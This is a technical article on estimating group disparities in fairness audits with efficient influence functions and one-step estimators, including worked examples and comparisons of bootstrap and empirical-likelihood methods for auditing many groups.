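# Efficient influence functions and one-step estimators for group disparities in fairness audits

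## The quantities a fairness audit estimates

A fairness audit measures how differently a decision process treats groups of people. The auditor collects records on a limited number of people, computes a figure such as the difference between the approval rates of men and women, and uses it to draw a conclusion about everyone the process affects. Some of these figures require only counting. Others depend on an unknown function, such as the probability that a person with certain features repays a loan, and the auditor must first learn it from data, usually with a machine learning model. Errors in the learned function carry over into the measured gap, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for them.

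The efficient influence function is a formula for how much each observation affects the quantity of interest. A one-step estimator uses that formula to correct a naive initial estimate. Statisticians have mostly applied this general method in causal inference. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Asemota and Hooker, 2025) applies it to gaps between groups.

### Sample, estimand, estimator, interval

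An audit uses a sample of n records, each containing a person's features X, group G and outcome Y. X may be a single number or an entire application file, and G and Y are each 0 or 1. The theory assumes that the records are independent draws from one population.

The outcome probability D(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) is the share of positive outcomes among everyone in the population with features x, with both groups pooled. The group probability π(x) = P(G=1 | X=x) is the share of those people who belong to group 1. The group shares p_1 and p_0 are the proportions of the whole population in groups 1 and 0.

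An estimand is the population quantity the auditor wants to learn, a single number that doesn't depend on the sample or model the auditor uses. An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate of that number from the sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method whose intervals would contain the estimand in about 95% of repeated samples. That rate applies to one estimand at a time, so a method whose intervals contain one gap about 95% of the time may contain another much less often.

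A confidence interval that contains zero is weak evidence for or against a disparity. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a small audit can miss a real violation, while a very large one will flag gaps too small to matter. They propose that auditors set a tolerance in advance and test whether the data show that the gap is within it.

### Three gaps

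The simplest estimand concerns a decision rule h that already exists, such as a lender's approval model, which maps features to a decision of 0 or 1. The fixed-rule gap is

E[h(X) | G=1] − E[h(X) | G=0],

the difference between the rates at which the rule selects the two groups. When it is zero the rule satisfies demographic parity, which Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation of a software package for fairness measurement, describes as equal selection rates across groups. A bank that wants to know whether its deployed model is even-handed in this sense needs the fixed-rule gap and nothing else.

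The outcome-probability gap puts the true outcome probability where the rule was:

E[D(X) | G=1] − E[D(X) | G=0].

The literature calls a gap of zero probabilistic demographic parity. Any score that predicts Y accurately from X must be close to D, so its average will differ between the groups by about the size of the gap. An auditor can use the gap to see whether accurate scores built on these features would show a disparity, whoever builds them.

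The raw outcome gap leaves the features out altogether:

E[Y | G=1] − E[Y | G=0].

The raw gap is the difference in observed outcome rates between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that when group labels are on record, a difference of two sample means estimates this gap simply and reliably. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) distinguishes the decision (the bank approved the loan) from the true outcome (the borrower would have repaid it). The raw gap describes the bank's conduct if Y records the decision, and its applicants if Y records the true outcome.

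Asemota and Hooker give the example of a university that has application materials X and admissions decisions Y and wants to know whether its process is unfair to some group. A committee made the decisions, so there is no rule h to audit. The university could compare admission rates, but that comparison ignores the application materials. It could also train a model to imitate the committee and audit that model, but the results, however precise, would describe the model rather than the committee's process. The outcome-probability gap avoids both problems because it is a property of the admissions process and takes the application materials into account. Asemota and Hooker call fairness of the process that generates the data "data fairness" and fairness of one particular predictor "model fairness".

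Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish the fairness of the data-generating process from the fairness of the predicted outcome. Definitions of the first do not refer to a predictor. In their example, a music school uses past admissions as a guide when admitting violinists. The fairness of the data depends on whether earlier committees discriminated. Even if they did not, this year's committee could introduce a disparity by using the fair data carelessly, so whether it judges applicants without bias is a separate question about prediction.

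### The identity linking the raw and outcome-probability gaps

The two population gaps differ by a term that measures how much group and outcome covary among people with the same features. The conditional covariance κ(x) = Cov(G, Y | X=x) is positive where group 1 has the higher outcome rate among people with features x, and negative where group 0 does.

Take group 1 first. Because G is either 0 or 1,

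E[Y | G=1] = E[G·Y]/p_1 and E[D(X) | G=1] = E[G·D(X)]/p_1.

Now average within each feature value before averaging over features. The conditional mean of a product equals the product of the conditional means plus the covariance, so

E[G·Y] = E[π(X)D(X)] + E[κ(X)], while E[G·D(X)] = E[π(X)D(X)].

Subtracting gives E[Y | G=1] − E[D(X) | G=1] = E[κ(X)]/p_1. For group 0 the indicator is 1 − G, whose covariance with Y is −κ(x), and the same steps give E[Y | G=0] − E[D(X) | G=0] = −E[κ(X)]/p_0. Subtract the second result from the first. Since p_1 + p_0 = 1, the sum 1/p_1 + 1/p_0 equals 1/(p_1 p_0), and therefore

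outcome-probability gap = raw outcome gap − E[κ(X)]/(p_1 p_0).

Chen and colleagues derived the two group terms while studying how to audit a lender that does not record race. Their estimator weights each outcome by the predicted probability that the person belongs to a group. They prove that in large samples the estimate differs from each group's outcome rate by exactly that group's covariance term. They treat the term as bias because they want the raw gap. For an auditor who wants the outcome-probability gap, it is the difference between two legitimate targets. The term is zero when outcome and group are independent given the features.

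The covariance equals π(x)(1 − π(x)) times the difference between the two groups' outcome rates at features x. So the identity splits the raw gap into a part that comes from the groups having different features and a part that comes from the groups having different outcome rates at the same features.

One of Chen and colleagues' hypothetical lending policies illustrates this. The advantaged and disadvantaged groups have 100 people each. Seventy of the advantaged group live in a high-income neighbourhood and 30 in a low-income one, and the disadvantaged group has the reverse split. The lender approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one. Overall approval rates are 55% and 45%, a raw gap of 0.10. With neighbourhood as the only feature, κ is 0.21 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods, the covariance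 term is −0.021/0.25 = −0.084, and the outcome-probability gap is 0.184. The raw gap understates the disparity that arises through neighbourhood because the lender partly offsets it.

A similar pattern appeared in real data from Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, which Fairlearn uses to warn about aggregate gaps. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and decisions within departments, taken together, favoured women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were harder to enter.

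The identity also shows that the outcome-probability gap can fail to answer the university's question. Suppose the two groups' files have the same distribution, but the committee admits group 1 applicants more readily than group 0 applicants with identical files. D pools the groups, so its average is the same in both and the outcome-probability gap is zero. All of the favouritism appears in κ. An auditor who reported only the gap would miss the most direct kind of discrimination. Asemota and Hooker therefore pair it with a measure of the association between group and outcome given the features.

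### A population small enough to compute by hand

Let X be 0 or 1 with equal chance, with π(1) = 0.8, π(0) = 0.2, D(1) = 0.7 and D(0) = 0.3, and let G and Y be independent given X. Each group then makes up half the population. In group 1, 80% of people have X = 1; in group 0, 20% do. The group means of D are

E[D(X) | G=1] = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

E[D(X) | G=0] = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38,

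and the outcome-probability gap is 0.24. Independence given X makes κ zero everywhere, so the raw outcome gap is 0.24 as well.

The fixed-rule gap depends on the rule. A rule that selects exactly the people with X = 1 selects 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 0.60, while a rule that selects everybody has a gap of zero. The gap of 0.24 therefore describes accurate scores, and an accurate yes-or-no rule made by thresholding those scores can have a much larger gap.

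Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this arrangement covariate shift, where the groups differ in their features but the outcome depends on the features in the same way for both. Adding each person's group as an input would then not improve on the best predictor that ignores group. A better model would not remove the 0.24. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues point out that a high-quality model fitted to representative data can still behave differently across groups because the groups' circumstances differ.

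Whether a disparity of 0.24 is unfair is a separate question, because demographic parity is one contested criterion among several. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares it with separation, under which scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency, under which a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups. The paper shows that when outcome rates differ between groups, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any two of the three criteria. The small population illustrates this conflict. Among people with a given value of D(X), the outcome rate equals that value in both groups, so the group averages of D(X) must equal the outcome rates of 0.62 and 0.38. Making the averages equal would break this match. Other audits compare the groups only among people with a positive outcome, a criterion known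 as equal opportunity.

Demographic parity can hold even when a company selects carefully from one group and carelessly from another. In a textbook example that Fairlearn repeats, a company hires from both groups at the same rate, but its careless hiring from the second sets that group up to perform badly. Kallus and colleagues say that how large a disparity is acceptable depends on its legal, ethical and regulatory context, and that the disparity must be measured first.

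### Evaluation uncertainty and training uncertainty

A fixed rule returns the same answer for the same person every time, as Huang and Hooker stress for pricing algorithms, so an audit's estimate varies only with which people are sampled. This variation, called evaluation uncertainty, shrinks as the audit sample grows.

The outcome-probability gap has a second source of uncertainty. D is unknown, so the auditor fits it on a training sample, and a different training sample would have produced a different fit. Enlarging the evaluation sample does not reduce this training uncertainty.

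The effect can appear in the small population if the group probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but D is 0.5 at both feature values, which makes the raw gap, the outcome-probability gap and κ all zero. A developer trains on 100 people, about 50 at each feature value, and uses the observed outcome shares as the fitted probabilities. Shares of 0.55 and 0.45 would not be unusual, since roughly a third of such samples show a difference of at least 0.10 in one direction or the other. The fitted model then averages 0.53 in group 1 and 0.47 in group 0. An auditor who checks it on 1,000 new people, treating the model as fixed, gets an interval of about 0.055 to 0.065. This interval is correct for the model's gap but wrong for the population's, and more evaluation data doesn't fix the error, since with 100,000 people the interval is ten times narrower and still excludes zero.

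Asemota and Hooker ran a simulation on this pattern with two independent signs as features. One is tied to group membership with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other is tied to the outcome. In the null setting the first sign is unrelated to the outcome, so any gap in a fitted model arises by chance in training. They drew 1,000 training sets at each of nine sizes between 100 and 2,000, and evaluated every fitted model on 50 fresh samples of up to 4,000 people. The fixed-model intervals remained roughly accurate for each model's own gap, but their coverage of the population gap could get worse when the evaluation sample grew and the training sample did not.

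Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explained differences in prediction error between groups by splitting each group's expected error into noise that no model can remove, bias from the choice of model, and variance from the draw of the training set. Two groups with identical distributions have equal noise and bias in expectation, so any apparent discrimination between them comes from variance. Variance can differ when one group has fewer training examples, and the paper's remedy is to collect more.

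Training uncertainty also appears in models fitted to real records. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) drew samples of 3,000 records from datasets on income, employment and mortgages, and trained 5,000 models on random partitions of each sample. They computed each model's gap in selection rates on the complete dataset, which removes evaluation uncertainty from the comparison. The highest and lowest gaps were often about 20% apart, while accuracy varied by less than 5% for almost every combination of dataset and method. These are extremes over thousands of models, so a typical pair would differ by less, and Hays and colleagues expect smaller variation in industry, where training sets are much larger.

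An institution that finds a gap in its model therefore needs to determine whether the population has one too. If the population has no gap, the model learned one from a small or unrepresentative sample, and retraining on more data is likely to help. Asemota and Hooker add that such a model should stay out of use in the meantime. If the population has a gap, as in the first version of the small example, more training data will only bring the model's average scores closer to 0.62 and 0.38.

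## Influence functions, worked out for a fixed decision rule

When the decision rule is fixed, the only uncertainty comes from evaluation, and the best estimator of the gap is the difference between the two observed selection rates. Applying the general theory proves that no more complicated estimator would do better, and the same steps work when the outcome probability is unknown and the best estimator is no longer obvious.

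### Paths, scores and the derivative of an estimand

We can't tell from a sample which of many nearly identical populations it came from. The more the gap varies among those populations, the less precisely we can estimate it. An influence function measures how much the gap changes when the population changes slightly.

Write p(o) for the probability of a record o = (x, g, y). A path is a family of distributions P_t, one for each small number t, that passes through the true distribution P at t = 0. A convenient one is

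p_t(o) = p(o) × (1 + t·s(o)),

where s is a bounded function with mean zero under P, so that the probabilities still add up to one. At t = 0.01, records with s(o) = 2 become 2% more common and records with s(o) = −1 become 1% rarer. Statisticians call s the score of the path. For any smooth path the score is the derivative of log p_t(o) with respect to t at t = 0, which in this case is just s(o). Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, stresses that a path is a device for proofs and not a model to fit, since it depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows.

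An estimand ψ has a value ψ(P_t) at every point of the path, and therefore a slope at t = 0. The influence function φ is the mean-zero, finite-variance function that gives this slope for every path at once:

slope of ψ(P_t) at t = 0 is E[φ(O)·s(O)].

The formula works like a gradient in ordinary calculus, where a single vector gives the slope in any direction through a dot product. For example, the overall selection rate, E[h(X)], has slope E[h(X)·s(O)] along the path. Since s has mean zero, subtracting the constant E[h(X)] from h(X) leaves the slope unchanged, so it also equals E[(h(X) − E[h(X)])·s(O)]. The influence function of the overall rate is therefore h(X) − E[h(X)].

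Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, recommend a quicker way to find φ. They mix a tiny share t of copies of one record into the population and differentiate the estimand with respect to t at t = 0, which gives the influence function at that record. The overall rate in the mixture is (1 − t)E[h(X)] + t·h(x), and its derivative is h(x) − E[h(X)], as before. Their tutorial works through many estimands this way, and Kennedy's review adds shortcuts, such as product and chain rules for influence functions. For models that restrict the data distribution in advance, Kennedy refers readers to older books, including one by Bickel and colleagues (1993).

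### The efficiency bound, and why there is only one influence function

The classical Cramér–Rao inequality limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity in a smooth family with one unknown parameter. Along a path with score s, no unbiased estimator from n records can have a variance below

E[φ·s]² / (n·E[s²]).

An auditor who knows that the population lies on this path has an easier problem than one who doesn't. The limit for each path therefore also applies to an auditor without that knowledge, and the largest limit is the most informative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[φ·s]² is at most E[φ²]·E[s²], with equality when s is proportional to φ, so the largest limit is Var(φ)/n, and Var(φ) is the efficiency bound.

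Kennedy gives a version that also covers biased estimators. In large samples, no estimator can keep n times its mean squared error below Var(φ) throughout even a small neighbourhood of the true population. The neighbourhood is needed because an estimator that always returned −0.10 would have zero error if the true gap were −0.10, but would be wrong for any other gap.

Suppose two functions, φ and φ′, both give the correct slope along every path. Then E[(φ − φ′)·s] = 0 for every permitted score s. If the model places no restriction on the data, the scores include functions arbitrarily close to φ − φ′, so E[(φ − φ′)²] = 0 and the two functions are the same. The only influence function is therefore the efficient one. All estimators whose large-sample error is an average of influence values, and which stay stable under tiny shifts of the population, then have the same large-sample variance.

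Restrictions on the data change this by ruling out some paths. The difference φ − φ′ then only has to be uncorrelated with the remaining scores, so there can be many influence functions. Projection turns any of them into the efficient one by removing the part that is uncorrelated with all the remaining scores. In *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, Zhang and Gao (2026) use projection to estimate how much of the variation in an outcome each factor explains when an experiment randomises several factors independently. The influence function that uses this independence has a variance no larger than that of the one that ignores it. An audit usually has no such knowledge to use, except possibly the size of each group.

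### Deriving the fixed-rule gap

Let μ_g = E[h(X) | G=g] be the selection rate in group g, so that the fixed-rule gap is μ_1 − μ_0. The rate in group 1 is a ratio,

μ_1 = E[G·h(X)] / E[G].

Along a path, the numerator has slope E[G·h·s] and the denominator has slope E[G·s]. The quotient rule gives the slope of the ratio:

E[G·h·s]/p_1 − μ_1·E[G·s]/p_1 = E[ (G(h − μ_1)/p_1) · s ].

The function that multiplies s has mean zero, so it is the influence function of μ_1. It agrees with Kennedy's general formula for a mean within one category. Group 0 works the same way with 1 − G in place of G, and the influence function of a difference is the difference of the influence functions:

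φ(O) = G(h(X) − μ_1)/p_1 − (1 − G)(h(X) − μ_0)/p_0.

A person affects the gap only through the rate of their own group. The effect is larger when their decision was unusual for the group and when the group is small. The formula divides by the group's share of the population, so it is undefined when that share is zero. Hines and colleagues show that the variance becomes infinite when the conditioning variable is continuous. If age is treated as continuous, an auditor can therefore use the formula to compare age bands, but not to compare people aged exactly 40 with people aged exactly 41.

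To build the one-step estimator, start from any guesses m_1 and m_0 for the two rates and add the sample average of the estimated influence function, using the observed group shares. For group 1 the calculation is

m_1 + (observed rate in group 1 − m_1) = observed rate in group 1.

The initial guess cancels out of the one-step estimate, which always equals the difference between the two groups' observed selection rates. If the initial guess is already that difference, the correction is exactly zero.

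The variance is just as simple. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the two parts of φ are never both nonzero and their variances add:

Var(φ) = Var(h | G=1)/p_1 + Var(h | G=0)/p_0.

For yes-or-no decisions, Var(h | G=g) is μ_g(1 − μ_g), so the influence function's variance divided by n is the square of the standard error that introductory courses teach for comparing two proportions. This variance is also the efficiency bound, so modelling the decisions from people's other features can't make the comparison more precise in large samples.

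Suppose the auditor knows a group's exact share of the population, perhaps from a census. Dividing the number selected by n·p_1, instead of by the observed number of group members, may look like a good use of this information. It gives an unbiased estimate with influence function

G·h/p_1 − μ_1 = G(h − μ_1)/p_1 + μ_1(G − p_1)/p_1.

The last term only records whether the sample happened to include too many members of group 1. It is uncorrelated with the term before it, so it adds its own variance, μ_1²·p_1(1 − p_1)/p_1², or

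μ_1²(1/p_1 − 1).

The asymptotic variance of the estimated rate in group 0 increases by μ_0²(1/p_0 − 1) in the same way. Knowing the share restricts the model in a way that allows several influence functions, and projecting onto the tangent space removes the extra term and leaves the original φ. The known share therefore doesn't lower the efficiency bound, and dividing by the observed share is still better than dividing by the known one.

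### An audit of 1,000 people

In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 people, 200 belong to group 1 and 800 to group 0. The rule selects 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, a gap of −0.10. Each person has one of four influence values.

| Group | Decision | People | Influence value | Sum of squared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected | 80 | 3.0 | 720 |
| 1 | rejected | 120 | −2.0 | 480 |
| 0 | selected | 400 | −0.625 | 156.25 |
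| 0 | rejected | 400 | 0.625 | 156.25 |

Adding one selected member to group 1 should move the estimate by about 3.0/1,000, or 0.003. Direct counting gives the same result, since the group's selection rate rises from 80 out of 200 (40%) to 81 out of 201 (40.3%). The squared values of φ sum to 1,512.5, so its variance is about 1.51 and the standard error is √(1.5125/1,000) = 0.039. A 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to −0.02. Group 1 is a fifth of the sample but contributes 1,200 of the 1,512.5, or 79% of the variance.

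The hardest path has φ itself as its score, and it moves the gap farther than any other path whose score has the same variance. With the same numbers and t = 0.01, selected members of group 1 become 3% more common and rejected members 2% less common, which raises the group's selection rate from 0.400 to 0.412. Group 0's rate falls from 0.500 to about 0.497. The gap moves by 0.0151, which is t times the variance of φ.

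Using known group shares instead of observed counts would make the estimated gap noticeably less precise here. Suppose the sample contained 220 members of group 1 and 780 of group 0, with the selection rates unchanged. Dividing by the observed counts still gives a gap of −0.10. Dividing by the expected counts of 200 and 800 gives rates of 0.44 and 0.4875, and a gap of about −0.05. The errors in the two rates shift the gap in the same direction, which adds a further 2μ_1μ_0 to the variance. In total, the standard error rises from 0.039 to 0.051.

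### Influence on a gap and influence on a model

In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) use the same derivative to reduce a disparity as well as measure it. They keep the classifier fixed and perturb only the disadvantaged group's feature distribution. For the gap in selection rates, their influence function is −h(x) + μ_0, which is the group 0 part of φ without the division by the group's share, because they change the group's composition but not its size. They follow the negative of this function step by step to a feature distribution with the smallest possible disparity, then use that distribution to build a preprocessor for the group's records.

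Machine learning researchers also use "influence function" for the effect of a training example on a fitted model, as in a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang that Wang and colleagues cite. That calculation estimates how the model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. In the audit, h never changes, and the influence values are computed for the audited people, who may not have been in the training data. A training-point calculation could help a bank find the loan records that made its model harsher on one group, but it does not give a standard error for the gap.

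### The selection-rate ratio

Many audits report the ratio μ_1/μ_0 instead of the difference. The chain rule supplies its influence function, a step that statisticians know as the delta method. It is simplest for the logarithm of the ratio. If φ_1 and φ_0 are the influence functions of the two rates, the log ratio has influence function φ_1/μ_1 − φ_0/μ_0, with variance

(1 − μ_1)/(μ_1·p_1) + (1 − μ_0)/(μ_0·p_0).

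In the audit of 1,000 people the ratio is 0.80. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1.5/200 + 1/800) = 0.094, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.96 after converting back from the log scale. Working on the log scale keeps the interval above zero and allows for the ratio's skewed distribution. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the original scale would give 0.65 to 0.95. The estimate equals the 0.80 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb from US employment practice, and plausible values lie well to either side of it.

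Ratios become unstable when few people are selected. If the rates were 4% and 5%, the ratio would still be 0.80, but its interval would run from about 0.38 to 1.68. The difference would be −0.01, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.02. With only 8 people selected from group 1, the normal approximation is also rough.

### Splitting a fixed sample between groups

Most of the variance comes from the small group, so extra records help much more there. Adding 200 people to group 1 would cut the standard error of the gap from 0.039 to 0.030, while adding an unlimited number to group 0 would cut it only to 0.035.

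An auditor who can choose how many people to sample from each group should minimise

Var(h | G=1)/n_1 + Var(h | G=0)/n_0

for a fixed total n = n_1 + n_0. The minimum comes from sampling each group in proportion to its standard deviation, σ_g = √(μ_g(1 − μ_g)), and the variance is then (σ_1 + σ_0)²/n. In the example the best split is 495 people from group 1 and 505 from group 0, with a standard error of 0.031. Sampling in proportion to the population would need about 1,540 people to match it.

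The best split depends on rates that the audit has not yet estimated, but an equal split is a safe default. If both rates lie between 20% and 80%, an equal split raises the variance by little more than 1% over the best split. For the ratio, the best sample sizes are proportional to √((1 − μ_g)/μ_g), which puts 551 people in group 1 here because its rate is lower.

Deliberately oversampling a group distorts the overall selection rate, which mixes the groups, so an auditor who compares a group with the overall rate must weight the groups back to their population shares. The gap between groups isn't distorted, since each group's rate is an average within that group.

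### Auditing many groups at once

Audits often cover combinations of race, sex and age, and compare each group with a reference rate. For a group A with population share p_A, the observed rate has influence function 1_A(h − μ_A)/p_A, where 1_A is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If the reference is the overall selection rate θ, the influence function of the difference is this expression minus h − θ, the influence function of the overall rate. In the running example, group 1's rate is 0.08 below the overall rate of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.031 for the difference. Estimated rates for groups with no members in common have uncorrelated errors, but the errors for women and for women under 25 are correlated because the same people enter both estimates.

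With 20 separate groups and no true disparities, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the groups and widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It is too conservative when groups overlap, and it can't handle an infinite collection of groups, such as every possible age range.

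Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead. They draw n records from the audit sample with replacement, recompute every group's disparity, and record the largest scaled change from the original values across all groups. After many repetitions, a high quantile of these maxima sets the margin for every group. The bounds hold for all groups together because the margin covers the largest error among them, and resampling whole records preserves the overlaps between groups.

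Estimates for tiny groups vary a lot and would dominate the maximum, so the basic version multiplies each movement by two factors, each close to the group's share of the sample. The margin then grows with the inverse square of the share. A group with 20% of the sample gets a margin 16 times as wide as a group with 80%, whereas the ordinary standard error would make it twice as wide for equally variable decisions. A rescaled version restores the standard-error pattern for groups above a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample, but gives slightly looser bounds for the largest groups.

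Cherian and Candès prove that the coverage of these bounds converges to exactly the chosen level. The proof assumes that the metric is bounded and that the collection of groups is not too complex, a condition that intervals, rectangles and half-spaces satisfy. In 200 simulated audits of a linear model's squared error over sub-intervals, nominal 90% bounds had 84% coverage with 100 records. With 1,600 records, coverage was 90.5% for the basic version and 88% for the rescaled version. With the same number of records, the rescaled version certified 74% of the sub-intervals that met the error threshold, compared with 38% for the basic version.

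Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee when flagging problem groups, one that limits the expected share of flags that are false. They used records on 6,781 people to audit COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. With the limit at 10%, the audit flagged nearly every group of under-25s for a false positive rate at least five points above average.

Empirical likelihood avoids resampling. It gives every record a weight and measures how far the weights must depart from equality for the weighted disparities to match a proposed set of values. Values that require very unequal weights fit the data badly. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. They also propose a Euclidean variant, which measures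 the departure from equal weights by squared distance and has a closed-form solution. The table gives their results for one simulated linear model with 4,000 records, 2,000 repetitions and a nominal level of 95%.

| Method | Coverage, 2 groups | Coverage, 10 groups | Simulation time, 2 groups | Simulation time, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap (basic version) | 90.4% | 92.9% | 34.8 min | 50.4 min |
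| Empirical likelihood | 95.5% | 94.2% | 0.9 min | 28.3 min |
| Euclidean variant | 95.2% | 92.6% | under 1 s | about 2 s |

The Euclidean variant's clearest advantage is speed. Standard empirical likelihood slows down as the number of groups grows, and took longer than the bootstrap with 10 groups and 400 records. The coverage comparison is harder to interpret. With two groups, the bootstrap covered about 90% at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 records, although the theorem of Cherian and Candès implies convergence to 95%. The shortfall didn't shrink with more data, which suggests that the bootstrap in the comparison was set up differently from the one in the theorem. For example, two one-sided 95% bounds used together would cover about 90% of the time.

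Estimating the reference rate from the same data is a more serious problem, because the chi-squared limit then fails in general. The estimated reference has its own influence function, which adds an error term of the same order as the group's, and the statistic leaves this term out. Tang and colleagues state that the limit still holds when the estimate replaces the unknown reference, but their simulations fix the reference at zero and so don't test this. In the audit of 1,000 people, treating group 0's rate as known would give group 1 a standard error of 0.035 instead of 0.039, and a nominal 95% interval would cover about 92% of the time. If the small group were the reference, coverage would fall to about 63%.

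The COMPAS analysis suggests that the effect is real. It compares how often Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend, with white defendants as the reference group. The reported 95% interval for the difference is 0.018 to 0.058, a margin of 0.020. With reoffending rates of about 60% in both groups, the margin could not be below 0.041, however the 2,174 reported records were split between the groups. The interval is probably at most half as wide as it should be.

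*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) imposes the stricter condition that the error in the reference be smaller than the usual 1/√n sampling error. A known benchmark or a rate from a much larger dataset meets this condition, but a rate computed from the audit sample does not. The bootstrap avoids this problem because it recomputes the reference in every resample.

Empirical likelihood also needs a finite list of groups with no redundancy. A list of women, men and everyone fails, because under exact parity the condition for everyone is the sum of the other two. The proofs of false-flag control in the two empirical-likelihood papers cover only groups that don't overlap. Cherian and Candès also cover overlapping groups when the metric is yes-or-no and the reference is known. For a short list of non-overlapping groups and a fixed benchmark, the Euclidean variant is a reasonable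 choice if the sample is large. For overlapping groups or an estimated reference, the bootstrap is safer.

The methods also have different criteria for passing. In their February 2026 paper, Tang and colleagues certify fairness whenever the data fail to reject zero disparity. Under that rule, an audit of 100 people with the same rates as the running example would certify fairness despite the gap of −0.10, because the standard error would be 0.123. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the bound lies on the acceptable side of the threshold, so a small sample makes certification harder.

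The later tolerance-based paper tests whether a disparity exceeds a limit set in advance, and separates formal findings of violation from early warnings. In large samples, the formal test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, which it reaches when the disparity is exactly at the limit. In the running example, the normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.036 on the size of the gap. This is good evidence of a gap, but not of one larger than the tolerance of 0.05. At the settings in the paper's simulations, the more sensitive of its two warning tests flags 5% of groups whose disparities are safely within the limit, however large the sample, and 12.6% of those exactly at it. An auditor who treated these warnings as findings would wrongly accuse about one in eight institutions at the limit.

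## Deriving the efficient influence function when outcome probabilities are unknown

Unlike a fixed rule, the outcome probability D depends on the population. The outcome-probability gap can therefore change because the distribution of features within the groups changes or because the outcome probability changes for people with the same features, and the influence function needs a term for each.

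Asemota and Hooker published the formula in 2025 without its intermediate steps. A 2026 revision, which adds Rudoler as an author, includes them. It uses the point-mass method, in which copies of one record make up a tiny share t of the population.

### How a conditional mean responds to one extra record

Call the copied record (x*, g*, y*). Suppose for now that the features take separate values, such as neighbourhoods, and let f(x) be the share of the population with features x. D(x) is itself a ratio: the share of people with features x and a positive outcome, divided by the share with features x. The mixture changes both parts. At the copied record's feature value,

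D_t(x*) = [(1 − t)f(x*)D(x*) + t·y*] / [(1 − t)f(x*) + t],

and the quotient rule gives the slope at t = 0:

D′(x*) = (y* − D(x*)) / f(x*).

The slope is zero at every other feature value, because the mixture shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The copied record moves D more when its outcome was unlikely given its features and when few people share those features.

The derivation also needs the slope of an average. When the function being averaged is fixed, the slope is its value at the copied record minus its average, as with the overall selection rate. Hines and colleagues also add the function's average slope if the function depends on the population.

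### The group 1 mean as a ratio

Write the group 1 mean as Ψ_1 = a/b, with a = E[G·D(X)] and b = p_1. The denominator is a plain average, so its slope is

b′ = g* − p_1.

The numerator averages a function that changes with the population, so its slope has the extra part:

a′ = g*D(x*) − a + E[G·D′(X)].

In the last expectation, only people with features x* contribute. They make up a share f(x*) of the population, and a share π(x*) of them belong to group 1, so the expectation equals

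f(x*) · π(x*) · (y* − D(x*)) / f(x*) = π(x*)(y* − D(x*)).

The share f(x*) cancels exactly because one record changes D a lot at a rare feature value, but few people have that value.

The quotient rule now gives the slope of Ψ_1 as (a′ − Ψ_1·b′)/b. Since a equals Ψ_1·p_1, the constants drop out, and without the stars the result is

φ_1(x, g, y) = [π(x)(y − D(x)) + g(D(x) − Ψ_1)] / p_1.

For group 0, put 1 − π(x) in place of π(x), 1 − g in place of g, and p_0 in place of p_1. The difference between the two is the efficient influence function of the gap:

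φ(x, g, y) = [π(x)/p_1 − (1 − π(x))/p_0] · (y − D(x)) + g(D(x) − Ψ_1)/p_1 − (1 − g)(D(x) − Ψ_0)/p_0.

The part that multiplies y − D(x) is the outcome term, and the rest is the membership term. The membership term is the influence function of the fixed-rule gap with D in place of h, and it accounts for chance variation in which people enter the sample. The outcome term appears because D is unknown. For a fixed rule, the slope D′ would be zero, so the outcome term would vanish.

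An auditor who fits a model and then treats it as fixed drops the outcome term, which can account for all of the uncertainty. In the earlier example where D is 0.5 at both feature values, D(x) equals both group means, so the membership term is zero for everyone. Each person's influence value, 0.6 or −0.6, comes entirely from the outcome term.

People outside a group can also affect that group's mean through the outcome term. In the small population, π is 0.8 at X = 1 and 0.2 at X = 0, and D is 0.7 and 0.3. If copies of a group 0 member with X = 1 and a positive outcome are mixed in to make up 1% of the population, group 1 keeps the same members, but D(1) rises from 0.7 to 0.7059 because D pools the groups. Since 80% of group 1 have X = 1, the group 1 mean rises from 0.62 to 0.6248. The formula predicts a rise of 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.3)/0.5 = 0.0048.

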